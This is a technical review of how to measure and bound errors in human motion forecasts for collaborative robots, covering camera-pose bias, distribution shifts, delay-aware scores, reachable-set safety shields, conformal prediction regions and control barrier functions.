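A robot at work has no motion capture, so the obvious way to score a forecast is to compare it with the pose that the cameras later report. This method underestimated MotionConformer's error on camera poses, giving 214 millimetres at one second when the true error was 228, and 94 millimetres at 0.4 seconds when the true error was 118.

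The scores are too low because the forecast and the later camera pose share some mistakes. Suppose a worker stands still and the estimator always places the wrist 40 millimetres too close to the elbow. The forecast and the next camera pose both put the wrist in that wrong place, so the measured error is zero although the true error is 40 millimetres. If x is the true position, b the estimator's constant error and e the forecast's additional error, the later camera pose is x + b and the forecast is x + b + e. The measured error is then the length of e, while the true error is the length of b + e. Random jitter in the camera pose raises the measured error, but in this experiment the shared mistakes had a larger effect.

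Training on the cameras' own output widens the relative gap between measured and true error, because the network learns to reproduce the estimator's mistakes. After the further training, the measured error at 0.4 seconds was 67 millimetres and the true error was 95 millimetres, 42% higher. The forecasts did improve, but a team that tracked only the measured error would have thought them much better than they were.

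The average true error cannot exceed the average measured error plus the pose estimator's average error at the forecast moment. With an estimator error of about 63 millimetres, the limit at one second is 214 + 63 = 277 millimetres, which is above the true average error of 228 millimetres. A team can use this limit if it has measured its pose estimator against an independent reference at least once, in the conditions where the robot works.

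### Separating image shifts from movement shifts

Some distribution shifts change the images but not the person's movement. In dim light, for example, a worker reaches for a screwdriver as usual, but the estimator locates the hand less accurately. Other shifts change the movement while the images stay clear, as when a worker kneels to look under the bench and the network was never trained on kneeling poses. Both kinds of shift can cause the same forecast error, so the size of the error does not identify the cause.

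To distinguish errors caused by unfamiliar movement from those caused by inaccurate camera poses, a team can record the same people with the robot's cameras and with motion capture, then run the forecasting network on each set of poses. A large error on the motion-capture poses suggests that the movement is unfamiliar. If the error is large only on the camera poses, the problem lies in the images or the pose estimator. The experiment by Bermuth and colleagues can be interpreted this way. A network trained on Human3.6M had an error of 143 millimetres, and one trained on other collections had an error of 149, so unfamiliar people and recordings added only 6 millimetres. Switching to camera poses added another 79. However, all the collections contain mostly everyday movement, so the 6-millimetre difference is little evidence of how the network would perform on unusual work.

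Image shifts and movement shifts need different remedies. Another camera, better lighting or a retrained pose estimator can help with an image shift. A movement shift calls for recordings of the missing movements, but these won't help when a pillar blocks the robot's only camera.

*Exploring 3D Human Pose Estimation and Forecasting from the Robot's Perspective* (Avogaro, Toaiari and colleagues, 2024) presents HARPER, a dataset of 17 people who each performed 15 actions with Spot, a four-legged robot about as high as a person's thigh. Spot filmed them with five greyscale and depth sensors on its body and a colour and depth camera on its gripper, while six motion capture cameras around the room recorded both the person and the robot. The two sets of recordings are synchronised to within 2 milliseconds. This precision matters because an offset of 20 milliseconds would add 40 millimetres of apparent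 error for a hand moving at 2 metres per second.

A site team should also split its recordings by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test data. If it shuffles single frames instead, frames from the same reach can end up in both sets, and the network is tested on movements it has already partly learned. The recordings should show the real task with its interruptions, such as dropping a tool, turning to answer a colleague or reaching back for a forgotten part.

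### Occlusion, clothing and light

Occlusion means that something hides part of the person from the camera. Most pose estimators still return a position for every joint, including the hidden ones, and Bermuth and colleagues note that they do not mark which positions are guesses. The forecasting network therefore receives a complete skeleton with a few wrong, unmarked joints.

Hoang, Zehni and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of 3D Human Pose Estimation*, damaged the Human3.6M videos in six ways to test the effect on pose estimation. They tested a common single-camera design, in which one network finds the joints in the 2D image and another, called a lifter, turns the sequence of 2D positions into a 3D pose. The table gives the errors of one widely used lifter after training on clean video and after training on a mixture that included damaged video.

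| Damage to the test video | Error after training on clean video (mm) | Error after training with damaged video (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patches that hide chosen joints | 117 | 91 |
| Patches that change position during the video | 99 | 82 |
| Cropped picture | 118 | 80 |
| Random speckle (impulse noise) | 97 | 74 |
| Grainy picture (Gaussian noise) | 94 | 73 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 68 |

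Occlusion and cropping did the most harm, and training on similar damage removed roughly a fifth to a third of the error they caused. These figures are optimistic because Hoang and colleagues scored only joints whose 2D position the damage had shifted little, which left out the roughly 13% of joints it affected most. This was reasonable for comparing lifters, since nobody can say exactly where a covered foot is, but a robot still has to account for that foot.

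Hoang and colleagues also replaced the network that finds joints in the picture with a lighter version, as a developer might to save computing time. The clean-trained lifter's average error rose from 101 to 118 millimetres. Most of the increase came from the weaker network itself, because a lifter trained for the lighter version still had an error of 116. The mismatch had a larger effect on a lifter that also used the joint finder's confidence scores. With the lighter version, its error was 99 millimetres when trained for the original and 89 when trained for the lighter one. A software update can therefore cause a distribution shift even if nothing in the room has changed.

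The grainy videos represent poor light, among other conditions. Unlike occlusion, poor light affects every joint and often every camera at once, so a second viewpoint helps less. A test should cover the darkest and brightest moments of the working day, including low sun through a window or the flash from nearby welding.

The evidence on how clothing affects accuracy is much weaker. Loose sleeves hide the elbow, and an apron or a long coat hides the hips and knees, so the estimator has to infer joints from folds in the fabric. Yet accurate reference data usually come from people in special clothing. Everyone in HARPER wore a suit with 37 reflective markers, and the network that found their joints was trained on pictures of people in such suits. Its score therefore doesn't show how accurate it would be for workers in overalls and gloves. To test ordinary clothing, a team needs a reference that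 does not require a suit, such as several extra cameras whose accuracy it has checked separately.

### The position of the camera

A camera in a new position shows the body from angles that may be rare in the training pictures. Different joints are hidden, and the camera measures depth from a different distance. Even an accidental turn of one degree, for example when a trolley knocks the camera, makes a joint 3 metres away appear about 52 millimetres from its true place. This error is the same in every frame, so comparing the forecasts with the camera's own later output would not reveal it.

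HARPER is an extreme case because Spot's cameras are close to the floor and move with the robot. When a person comes near, the cameras capture only part of the body, often just the legs. Avogaro and colleagues measured an average error of 168 millimetres for visible joints. The depth readings were noisiest when the person was far away.

They then forecast the person's movement from three kinds of input. When joints were missing, another network filled them in before the forecast. The table shows EqMotion's errors at the end of each forecast. EqMotion was the most accurate of their three forecasting networks on exact poses.

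| Input to the forecast | Error at 0.4 s (mm) | Error at 1 s (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All joints, exact positions | 70 | 196 |
| Only joints within the robot's view, exact positions | 182 | 311 |
| Joints estimated from the robot's own cameras | 333 | 474 |

At 0.4 seconds, missing joints added 112 millimetres of error, and inaccurate positions for the visible joints added another 151. A single score would combine these two effects. Better depth sensors would not recover the missing joints, but an extra camera on a wall would address them directly.

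The camera position also changed which actions were difficult to predict. With exact input, walking towards the robot and swerving aside was among the easiest, with an average error of 25 millimetres over the first 0.4 seconds. With only the joints in view, the error was 344 millimetres, the largest of any action. This is probably because the person leaves the cameras' view while passing, which is when the robot most needs to know where the person is.

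Avogaro and colleagues predicted contact up to one second ahead by checking whether the forecast person and the robot's planned movement would come within 10 centimetres of each other. The dataset contains accidental bumps, which the participants acted out, and deliberate touches, kicks and punches. The system predicted 95% of the accidental contacts when given exact input, but 65% when using the robot's own cameras. The same change in input reduced the figure from 96% to 90% for deliberate touches and from 91% to 52% for kicks.

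The share of accidental contacts that the system missed rose from 5% to 35%, which is a major decline for a safety function, although Avogaro and colleagues describe the overall decline as not major. The comparison also leaves out the hardest cases, because the forecasting test excluded sequences in which no joint was visible to the robot.

### Unfamiliar actions

A network trained on only some kinds of movement tends to continue any new movement as if it were a familiar one. In an early test of this, Bourached, Griffiths and colleagues (2020, *Generative Model-Enhanced Human Motion Prediction*) trained a graph network on walking alone and tested it on 14 other actions from Human3.6M, such as eating and smoking. The average joint-angle error 0.4 seconds ahead was 0.65 for walking and 1.27 for the other actions. Adding a second branch, which learned to reconstruct movements as well as to forecast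 them, reduced the error on the other actions to 1.21.

The doubling overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because walking has a repeating rhythm that makes it easy to forecast in joint angles. Many other actions would be harder to forecast even for a network trained on them. Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity alone requires comparing two networks on the same action, one trained on data that included the action and one trained on data that did not.

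Three years later, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Auxiliary Learning for Adaptive Human Pose Prediction*, left out one action at a time and trained on the rest. On the CMU data, their network's error one second ahead ranged from 36 millimetres for walking to 120 for jumping when those actions were left out of training. The paper compares methods with each other and has the same limitation, because it does not report matching results for the same actions after training on them.

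Bermuth and colleagues come closer to making the missing comparison. They found a 6-millimetre difference between a network trained on Human3.6M and one trained on other collections. With enough varied training data, forecasts of ordinary movement seem to transfer well to new recordings, at least when the poses are exact. The older results probably exaggerate the loss of accuracy for a model trained on many hours of movement, because they came from networks trained on a narrow set of actions. None of these tests covers a mechanic working overhead or a nurse bending over a bed, so the team still has to record such movements itself.

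How hard an action appears to predict also depends on the coordinates. Walking is one of the easier actions for relative poses, and Cui and colleagues report an error of 52 millimetres at one second. In absolute coordinates, Bermuth and colleagues found errors of 225 millimetres for walking and 63 for sitting. Relative scores leave out the person's movement through the room, so a team that uses them to identify difficult actions could test the wrong ones.

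### Unfamiliar people

People differ in height, proportions and rhythm, which affects both pose estimation and motion prediction. Cui and colleagues trained on all but one Human3.6M actor at a time and tested on the one left out. Their own network's average error one second ahead ranged from 107 to 123 millimetres, depending on the actor. An older transformer's error ranged from 125 to 148 millimetres, and the same actor was the hardest for both networks.

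The standard test on Human3.6M holds back one actor, subject 5, so many published scores measure how well a method forecasts one person's movement. HARPER tests on five people, all students like its other participants. If a network predicts the movements of one worker in ten badly, a random group of five workers has a 59% chance of including no such worker. Older people, patients and wheelchair users differ even more from the people in the training data.

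As a remedy, Cui and colleagues proposed continuing to train the network during use so that it adapts to the movement it has just received. In their test on unseen actions, this reduced the error in predictions one second ahead from about 110 to 104 millimetres. In a safety function, the method would have a serious drawback, because the network in operation would no longer be the one that the team tested.

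### Carried objects

Carrying something changes how a person looks on camera and how they move. A box hides the hands and chest, and its weight makes the person lean back and turn more slowly. The load may also limit where the person can go next, for instance to the nearest free shelf. Bermuth and colleagues suggest giving forecasting networks the positions of objects and obstacles, but leave this to future research.

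A carried object can also be a hazard. If a worker turns with a two-metre pipe on one shoulder, the end of the pipe can swing into the robot and knock the worker over even when every joint forecast is perfect. An error score based on joints does not measure this risk. The test recordings should therefore include the largest things people carry at the site, and the team should measure how far they extend beyond the forecast body.

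### People who respond to the robot

People slow down, lean away or wait when a robot moves near them. The data a team collects therefore depends on how the robot behaved at the time, and a new speed or path can change how people move. The operators in the CHICO dataset worked beside an arm limited to 0.2 metres per second, and they might well behave differently next to one moving at 1 metre per second.

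Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a network that receives the recent movement of both the person and the robot. One branch forecasts the person's movement and another the robot's, and the two exchange information about how close the bodies are and whether they are approaching or separating. Using recorded joint positions from three datasets, Liu and colleagues compared the network with a simpler version that receives only the person's movement. For forecasts one second ahead, adding the robot's movement reduced the error from 103.7 to 100.1 millimetres on HARPER, from 81.0 to 78.7 on CHICO and from 47.1 to 46.7 on a set of kitchen tasks.

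These gains are small, and simply adding the robot's movement to an existing network often made its forecasts worse. One transformer's error on CHICO rose from 88 to 120 millimetres when it received the robot's movement. Among the HARPER actions that Liu and colleagues list separately, the improved network still had its largest errors when a person walked into the robot, where accuracy matters most. Its error at one second was 183 millimetres when the person walked into the robot's side and 209 when they walked into its back, against an average of 100 over all actions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes of movement, which a network that gives a single forecast handles poorly.

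The tests used only the robot movements in the recordings, so they do not show how accurate the forecasts are after somebody reprograms the robot. A team can measure the effect by recording the same people with both the old and new programs and comparing the forecast errors. Until then, a score from before the change is weak evidence of accuracy after it.

### Errors that include the delay

A forecast is already partly out of date when it reaches the robot. Bermuth and colleagues propose a score that accounts for this, the forecast after delay error (FADE). If computing a forecast takes L milliseconds and the score applies t milliseconds ahead, then

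FADE = MPJPE × (1 + L / t)

The formula assumes the error grows linearly over the short delay. For one slow network, which needed about 167 milliseconds per forecast, the formula raised the one-second error from 197 to 230 millimetres. The other delay figure, the fast change estimate, is the distance a limb moving at 2 metres per second covers during one run of the network, which is 333 millimetres for this one.

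Both figures leave out the time for taking the images and finding the joints, because it is the same for every forecasting network behind the same cameras. A safety assessment has to include it. If a pipeline takes 66 milliseconds, the median for the one by Thumm and colleagues, and its error at 0.4 seconds is the 118 millimetres from the camera test, the formula gives 118 × (1 + 66/400) = 137 millimetres. A team that stores the time of each image can avoid the approximation by measuring the forecast's error 466 milliseconds after the image, when the robot would come to rest.

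### What to report besides the average

In an invented example, one model misses the wrist by 100 millimetres in every forecast. Another misses by 60 millimetres in 98% of forecasts and by a metre in the other 2%, so its average error is lower, at 79 millimetres. If the robot leaves 160 millimetres of clearance, the first model's error never exceeds the clearance, but at 25 forecasts per second the second model's does about 1,800 times an hour. Those failures would probably come in bursts, for example whenever the person reaches behind a trolley, so the robot would get no good forecast in between to correct the error.

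This difference shows up in the high percentiles. The 99th percentile, the error that 99% of forecasts stay below, is 100 millimetres for the first model and a metre for the second. Even so, 90 forecasts an hour have errors above the 99.9th percentile. Estimating that percentile takes more data than the number of frames suggests, because successive forecasts of one reach are nearly identical. An hour of recording yields 90,000 forecasts but perhaps only a few hundred separate movements.

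The team should compute these percentiles for each joint, because error varies widely between joints. In the unified benchmark, MotionConformer's average error at one second was 143 millimetres over the whole body, but about 104 for the hips and 221 for the right wrist. Faster joints are generally harder to forecast. Avogaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between a joint's average speed and its forecast error. Hands move fast, and workers put them next to the gripper.

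Breaking down prediction error by person and by condition shows who bears the risk. The test report should give separate results for the person, task, lighting and clothing with the largest errors. If one worker's 99th-percentile error is twice that of the others, the clearance has to suit that worker or the robot has to work differently near them.

The direction of the error also matters for the separation distance. A wrist that is 150 millimetres farther from the robot than forecast causes an unnecessary slowdown at worst, but one that is 150 millimetres nearer uses up the margin. It is therefore useful to report how much closer the real joint was to the robot than forecast, with the delay included.

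Finally, the score must include the cases where the system produced no usable output. Hoang and colleagues left out the joints that the damage had displaced most, Avogaro and colleagues left out sequences without a visible joint, and Bermuth and colleagues reused an earlier pose in the 0.1% of frames where the estimator did not find the person or had too little confidence. These choices are reasonable for comparing networks, but 0.1% is 90 frames in an hour of operation at 25 frames per second. A safety report should state how many such frames there were, how long the longest gap lasted and how close the person was to the robot at the time.

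## Bounding where the person could be

Error percentiles describe past forecasts. Before a robot moves, it needs a region to avoid until it stops, and that region should contain the person even when the forecast is wrong. Engineers either derive the region from a limit on how fast people move or size it from a forecast's measured errors.

### Regions from a speed limit

The reachable set of a moving system contains every state it could get to from its possible starting states, under any inputs and disturbances within their limits. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) compute such sets for both the robot and the person in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. The robot's set allows for small deviations from its planned path, and the person's set allows any movement below a top speed. Computers usually can't calculate the exact set, so the software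 computes a larger one that is certain to contain it. This approximation can make the robot avoid more space than necessary, but it doesn't make the robot less safe.

For a point on the body, the region is a ball. Its radius t seconds from now is

r(t) = r_body + δ + v_max × (Δ + t)

where r_body is the thickness of the body part, δ the largest error in its measured position, Δ the longest measurement delay and v_max the top speed. With invented values of 0.05 metres each for r_body and δ, a delay of 0.07 seconds and a top speed of 2 metres per second, a hand's ball has a radius of 1.04 metres after 0.4 seconds. The speed term accounts for 0.94 metres of that.

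The ball contains the hand only if δ, Δ and v_max are true maximums. In their 2024 experiments, Thumm and colleagues measured people with a marker-based tracking system, for which it is reasonable to assume a maximum error. A camera pipeline has no known maximum error. In the test by Bermuth and colleagues, the pose estimator was off by 63 millimetres on average, but it could still have missed some joints by half a metre.

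The speed limit is also lower than the fastest a person can move. In an earlier version of their paper on vision-based collaboration, Thumm and colleagues used the 1.6 metres per second that ISO 13855 gives for walking, and 2.07% of the recorded joint positions fell outside the resulting regions. They raised the limit to 2 metres per second in the revised version. Busellato and colleagues recorded a hand moving at up to 7.4 metres per second. Some of their highest values may be tracking errors, since the peak acceleration they recorded was about 26 times that of gravity, but a person snatching a hand away can certainly exceed 2 metres per second.

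### How a safety shield checks each movement

A region for the person is useful only if the robot can be sure of stopping outside it. SARA shield provides this check, and its method goes back to Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. Their arm took its targets from a neural network that had learned by trial and error, and nobody could prove anything about that network's choices. The network chose a new target about five times a second, while the shield checked the movement about 250 times a second, or once every 4 milliseconds. Each check has these steps:

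1. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of the planned movement.
2. It adds a braking manoeuvre that starts where this piece ends and brings the arm to a complete stop. The manoeuvre follows the planned path, so braking changes the arm's timing but not its route. Ordinary movements keep to gentle limits on acceleration, but the braking manoeuvre may use everything the motors can physically do.
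3. For each short interval until the arm is at rest, the shield computes the space each robot link could sweep through and the space each body part could reach. It represents both as capsules, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap.
4. If no pair overlaps in any interval, the robot carries out the 4-millisecond piece, and the shield stores the braking manoeuvre.
5. If any pair overlaps, the shield rejects the new piece and the robot begins the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle. In the next cycle the shield tries again.

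Suppose the check passes in cycle 100 and fails in cycle 101 because a worker leans in. The arm starts to brake along the route that passed in cycle 100. If the worker leans back and the check passes in cycle 106, the arm speeds up again after 20 milliseconds of braking, without having stopped.

The proof of safety is by induction. A robot at rest is safe by definition, because the rule counts only contact with a moving robot as dangerous. After that, the robot always has a braking manoeuvre that passed the test, and it replaces that manoeuvre only with a newer one that also passed. The older manoeuvre stays valid while the person moves, because the test covered everything the person could do until the robot came to rest. The proof therefore holds for any planner, however bad, but depends entirely on the regions in step 3.

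The 2024 version of SARA shield also allows contact if the robot's energy is low enough. It uses the reachable sets to check whether the robot could clamp a body part. Clamping is possible only if the person's reachable set overlaps a solid surface such as the table, the gap between robot and surface is narrower than the body part, and the robot is moving towards the surface. When the shield can rule out clamping, it applies a higher energy limit, because tests on skin found that unclamped impacts caused critical injuries only at speeds 5 to 20 times higher than clamped ones. An older contact mode, described in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. For the newer version, Thumm and colleagues assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so the energy limits do not cover a worker who lunges at the arm.

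### Calibrating a region for one joint

Thumm and colleagues keep the shield in their vision-based system but replace the regions in step 3 with conformal prediction sets. A conformal prediction set is a region around a forecast, sized on held-out data to contain the true value with a chosen probability. In the split form of the method, a team trains the network on one part of its data and uses another part, the calibration data, only to size the regions.

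For each calibration example, the team compares the error with the uncertainty that the network predicted:

s = e / σ

Here e is the distance between the forecast and true positions of the joint, and σ is the standard deviation that the network predicted in the direction where it was least certain. This σ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the predicted covariance matrix. An error of 60 millimetres scores 1.5 if the network predicted a σ of 40 millimetres, and 6 if it predicted 10 millimetres.

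If ε is the acceptable probability of a miss and n the number of calibration examples, the threshold α is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

For a new forecast, the region is a sphere around the forecast position with radius ασ. As an example, consider nine invented scores: 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.7 and 4.0. For a region that contains the joint 80% of the time, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold α is the eighth-smallest score, 2.7. If the network predicts a σ of 15 millimetres for a resting wrist and 40 millimetres for a moving one, the spheres have radii of about 41 and 108 millimetres.

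The sphere contains the joint with probability at least 1 − ε if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of observing them together does not depend on their order. The new score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1 when listed with the n calibration scores. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because of how k was chosen. In that case the new score is no larger than α, so the error is no larger than ασ and the joint is inside the sphere.

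The proof holds for any network and any distribution of errors. A poor forecaster still gets valid spheres, but they are larger. If a forecaster's uncertainty estimates are too small by the same factor everywhere, its scores and the threshold rise by that factor, so the spheres are the same as they would be with correct estimates.

### How much calibration data a high target needs

The rule fails if k is larger than n, because there is no k-th score. In the example with nine scores, a 95% region would need a tenth. The smallest usable n is (1 − ε) / ε, which is 19 for a 95% region, 99 for 99% and 9,999 for the 99.99% that Thumm and colleagues chose.

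With exactly 9,999 examples, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration data, so a single odd frame can set the size of every later region. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, so the true miss rate for a particular set can be higher. It exceeds 2 in 10,000 whenever all 9,999 scores fall below the level that a new score has a 2 in 10,000 chance of exceeding. The probability of this is 0.9998 to the power of 9,999, or about 13.5%. A team that wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1 miss in 10,000 needs about 30,000 examples.

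The examples also have to be independent, or at least exchangeable, and successive frames of video are not. In the system by Thumm and colleagues, each forecast uses 50 poses and shares 49 of them with the next forecast. One way to avoid overlap is to cut the recordings into separate 2.4-second pieces, each containing two seconds of history and the 0.4 seconds to be forecast. This requires 6.7 hours of recordings for 9,999 examples, which is longer than all of Human3.6M. Even without overlap, several hours of one person's movement contain little information about how much people differ.

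### From one joint to a whole forecast

The guarantee applies to one joint at one moment. A forecast of 13 joints over 10 time steps consists of 130 spheres, and the shield relies on all of them being right. If each sphere misses with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one misses can be as high as 130 × 0.0001 = 1.3%. In practice the probability is lower because some misses occur together, as when someone swings an arm unexpectedly and moves the elbow and wrist at once.

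A team could give each sphere a stricter target, such as 0.0001 / 130, but this would take about 1.3 million independent calibration examples. The team could use fewer examples by scoring each forecast by the largest of its 130 scores and calibrating a single threshold on those maximums. The same proof then applies to forecasts instead of joints, and 9,999 examples are again enough. However, the hardest joint and time step determine the threshold for all the others.

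The choice also affects how to interpret published coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the predicted region. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) calibrates a separate 95% interval for each coordinate of each joint. The three intervals for one joint form a box, which may miss the joint up to 15% of the time. The paper also describes a variant with one score for the whole trajectory, which is closer to what a robot needs.

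The forecast gives positions only every 40 milliseconds, but the shield also checks times in between. For those times, Thumm and colleagues take the last sphere before the required moment and let it grow at 2 metres per second, by up to 8 centimetres before the next sphere replaces it. They do the same beyond the end of the forecast. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop and the image is already 66 milliseconds old, the last sphere has to grow by another 13 centimetres. The capsule for each limb uses the larger of its two spheres and adds the thickness of the limb from a German standard on body measurements.

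### The measured size and reliability of the regions

Thumm and colleagues compared four ways of drawing the region on Human3.6M. In the worst-case model, the region starts as a calibrated sphere around the last estimated pose and grows at 2 metres per second. The uncalibrated version relies on the network's own uncertainty and assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the radius of a sphere with the median volume.

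| Region | Joint positions missed per 10,000 | Median volume (m³) | 95th-percentile volume (m³) | Median radius (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case model | 0.05 | 0.686 | 3.244 | 0.55 |
| One threshold for all joints and times | 0.01 | 0.413 | 6.352 | 0.46 |
| Separate threshold for each joint and time | 1.6 | 0.090 | 0.651 | 0.28 |
| No calibration | 68 | 0.011 | 0.174 | 0.14 |

The separately calibrated regions have a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case model's. The radius matters more for a robot because it determines how close the arm can come. It shrinks only by half, but that reduction of about 27 centimetres is still useful on a crowded bench. However, the sphere is centred on the forecast position, so when the network forecasts a reach towards the robot, the region moves towards the robot too.

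Calibration made the regions about twice as wide as the network's own uncertainty estimates would have, and reduced the misses from 68 to 1.6 per 10,000. This is good evidence against using a network's uncertainty estimates without calibration. The miss rate is still above the target of 1 per 10,000. For a single threshold, chance alone would produce an excess this large in about one calibration set in five, even with 9,999 independent examples. Chance may not be the whole explanation, because in the first version of the paper 1.75% of positions also fell outside the regions when the target was 1%. Thumm and colleagues concluded that the test person in that version had moved faster than the person in the calibration data.

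The reported probability that a forecast contains at least one miss is 1.3% for the separate thresholds and 0.046% for the single one. These figures appear to be upper confidence limits, not simple counts, since a rate of 0.01 misses per 10,000 positions means that at most 0.013% of forecasts can contain one. At 25 forecasts per second, 1.3% would mean one forecast with a miss every three seconds on average. Few of these would lead to a collision, because the robot would also have to be where the person is.

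The single threshold is safer, and its median volume is 40% below the worst-case model's, but its largest regions are about twice as big as the worst-case ones. A designer can avoid this by using only the part of each region that overlaps the worst-case one. The overlap misses the person if either region does, so its miss rate can be as high as the sum of the two, but here both are tiny.

### The test behind these results

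Thumm and colleagues trained their network on five people from Human3.6M, used half of a sixth person's recordings to choose settings and the other half for calibration, and tested on a seventh person. Human3.6M contains about 27 minutes of movement per person on average, so half of one person's recordings is roughly 14 minutes, or about 340 separate pieces of 2.4 seconds. That is far short of the 9,999 needed, so the data can't establish the 99.99% reliability set in the method. Testing on one person also can't show how much the miss rate varies between workers.

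Thumm and colleagues also removed test movements in which any joint exceeded 2 metres per second, because the worst-case model assumes that these cannot happen. This explains much of that model's low miss rate. It also means that the learned regions were not tested on some of the sudden movements that are hardest to forecast. A team that repeats the test should report results with and without the fast movements, since a startled worker can exceed the limit.

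The actors were recorded in an otherwise empty laboratory, and Thumm and colleagues added a simulated robot afterwards, so nobody could flinch from it, reach around it or lean on it. In a separate trial with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. That trial used a single depth camera, whereas the dataset was recorded with several colour cameras, and a threshold calibrated on one setup has no formal guarantee on another.

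### When the new data differ from the calibration data

Exchangeability rarely holds where the robot works, and this is the strongest reason to doubt conformal regions. Earlier tests of pose estimators and forecasts show several ways it can fail, such as a new camera angle, poor light, an unfamiliar task or a person unlike those in the data. Zhang and Carlone (2025), who estimate people's pose and body shape from video in *CUPS*, acknowledge that such data are not fully exchangeable. Smaller regions can themselves shift the data, because they let the robot come closer and people respond to it.

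A rough calculation shows how much a high coverage target depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. If errors follow a normal distribution, a sphere with a radius of 4.6 standard deviations contains the joint 99.99% of the time. If the errors in use are 50% larger and the network does not raise its predicted uncertainty, the sphere misses the joint about once in 40 forecasts, 250 times more often than intended. If the errors grow by a factor of 2.3, as they did for one network when Bermuth and colleagues replaced exact poses with poses estimated from cameras, it misses a quarter of the time. Real errors are not normally distributed, so the exact numbers will differ. A network that raises its predicted uncertainty on difficult inputs would do better.

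Even when the data are perfectly exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over all situations. If sudden reaches make up 1% of the frames and all the misses happen during them, an overall rate of 1 miss in 10,000 means 1 in 100 during a sudden reach. Hossain and colleagues note that strong guarantees for particular situations remain difficult in general. Calibrating separate thresholds for different activities, or for hands close to the robot, partly addresses this, but each group then needs its own 9,999 examples.

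To address the lack of exchangeability, Zhang and Carlone give two bounds on the coverage gap, the amount by which actual coverage can fall short of the promised coverage. Such a bound is informative for a 90% region, where a gap of 1 percentage point changes little, but the same gap for a 99.99% region would allow about a hundred times as many misses as the target.

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the region during operation. It makes the region larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. If ε is the target miss rate, ε_t the rate the system currently aims for, and γ the step size, then

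ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ × (ε − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. When ε_t falls to zero or below, the region becomes unlimited and cannot miss, so ε_t stays within a narrow range around 0 to 1. Adding up the equation over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from ε by (ε_1 − ε_(T+1)) / (γT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds whatever the person does, even if the data change constantly. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), on robots that move through crowds, cites this approach and a later version for arbitrary shifts.

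The method suits moderate targets better than the very strict ones that safety functions need. With a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and a typical step size of 0.005, one miss pushes ε_t to about −0.005, and it recovers by only 0.0000005 per forecast. At 25 forecasts per second, the region stays unlimited for six and a half minutes after every miss. The formula guarantees a miss rate within 1 in 10,000 of the target only after about 22 hours of operation, and the system learns to widen its regions from misses that happen next to a real person. The robot also has to detect its misses, but it can only compare its forecast with a later camera pose, so it cannot detect any error that the two share.

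Wider regions protect against moderate shifts without any feedback. A single threshold for the whole forecast provides extra room, and a designer can add a fixed allowance for a shift measured on site. Hossain and colleagues widen each region by a factor that rises when the network's internal representation of a movement is unlike those in the training data. On Human3.6M, the 10% of forecasts with the highest factors had 1.79 times the average error, so the factor identifies many difficult cases. They warn that it depends on what the network has learned and cannot be relied on to detect every unfamiliar input.

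The remaining option is to fall back to the worst-case model whenever a runtime monitor detects unfamiliar input. This replaces an assumption about data with one about human speed, which is easier to examine. But the fallback still needs the person's current position, which comes from the same cameras. If fog on the lens made the input unfamiliar, the starting sphere is unreliable too. The region can instead grow from the last trusted pose, but at 2 metres per second its radius exceeds 2 metres after one second, and the robot then has to stop or rely on a separate sensor. Thumm and colleagues respond differently at first, by reusing earlier forecasts for a short time, but they note that the calibration does not cover these reused forecasts.

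### Guarantees in a learned latent space

Some methods calibrate the forecast before converting it to positions in metres. *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting* (Ma, Li and Liang, 2026) uses a network that encodes each movement in a latent space, an internal coordinate system that the network learns. The method calibrates regions in that space with a copula, a function that describes how errors at different times occur together. This is attractive because a region in the latent space can capture how 130 joint positions move together, which separate spheres cannot.

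The robot, however, needs to know where the hand is in the room. A latent-space guarantee holds exactly in metres only if each code corresponds to one movement and the software converts the entire region back into metres. If the software converts only a sample of points from the region, or draws a simple shape around them, the result may leave out movements that were inside the latent region. Thumm and colleagues report 79.3% coverage for a latent-space guarantee with a 95% target, about four times the target miss rate. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that their experiments confirm the uncertainty estimates. Teams using any method should measure coverage in metres, for each joint and for complete forecasts, on people who were not in the calibration data.

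### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function protects the person without an explicit test of a stopping path. It defines a quantity h that must stay at or below zero and limits the robot's commands accordingly. In the version by Busellato and colleagues,

h = d_min + m − d

where d is the distance between the operator's hand and the last section of the arm, d_min the smallest permitted distance and m a margin that grows with the forecast's uncertainty. In each control cycle, an optimiser looks for the command that is closest to the planner's and does not let h rise faster than a set limit. The limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. The controller applies this condition to the present position of the hand and to its forecast positions over the next second.

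Two features prevent this from being a guarantee. Busellato and colleagues cap the margin m at d_min, so if the minimum distance is 10 centimetres, the robot is never required to keep more than 20, however uncertain the forecast is. The optimiser can also violate the distance condition in exchange for a penalty, because otherwise there might be no command that satisfies it. The penalty for violating the forecast part of the condition falls by at most 5% as uncertainty rises, but in a safety function it should rise.

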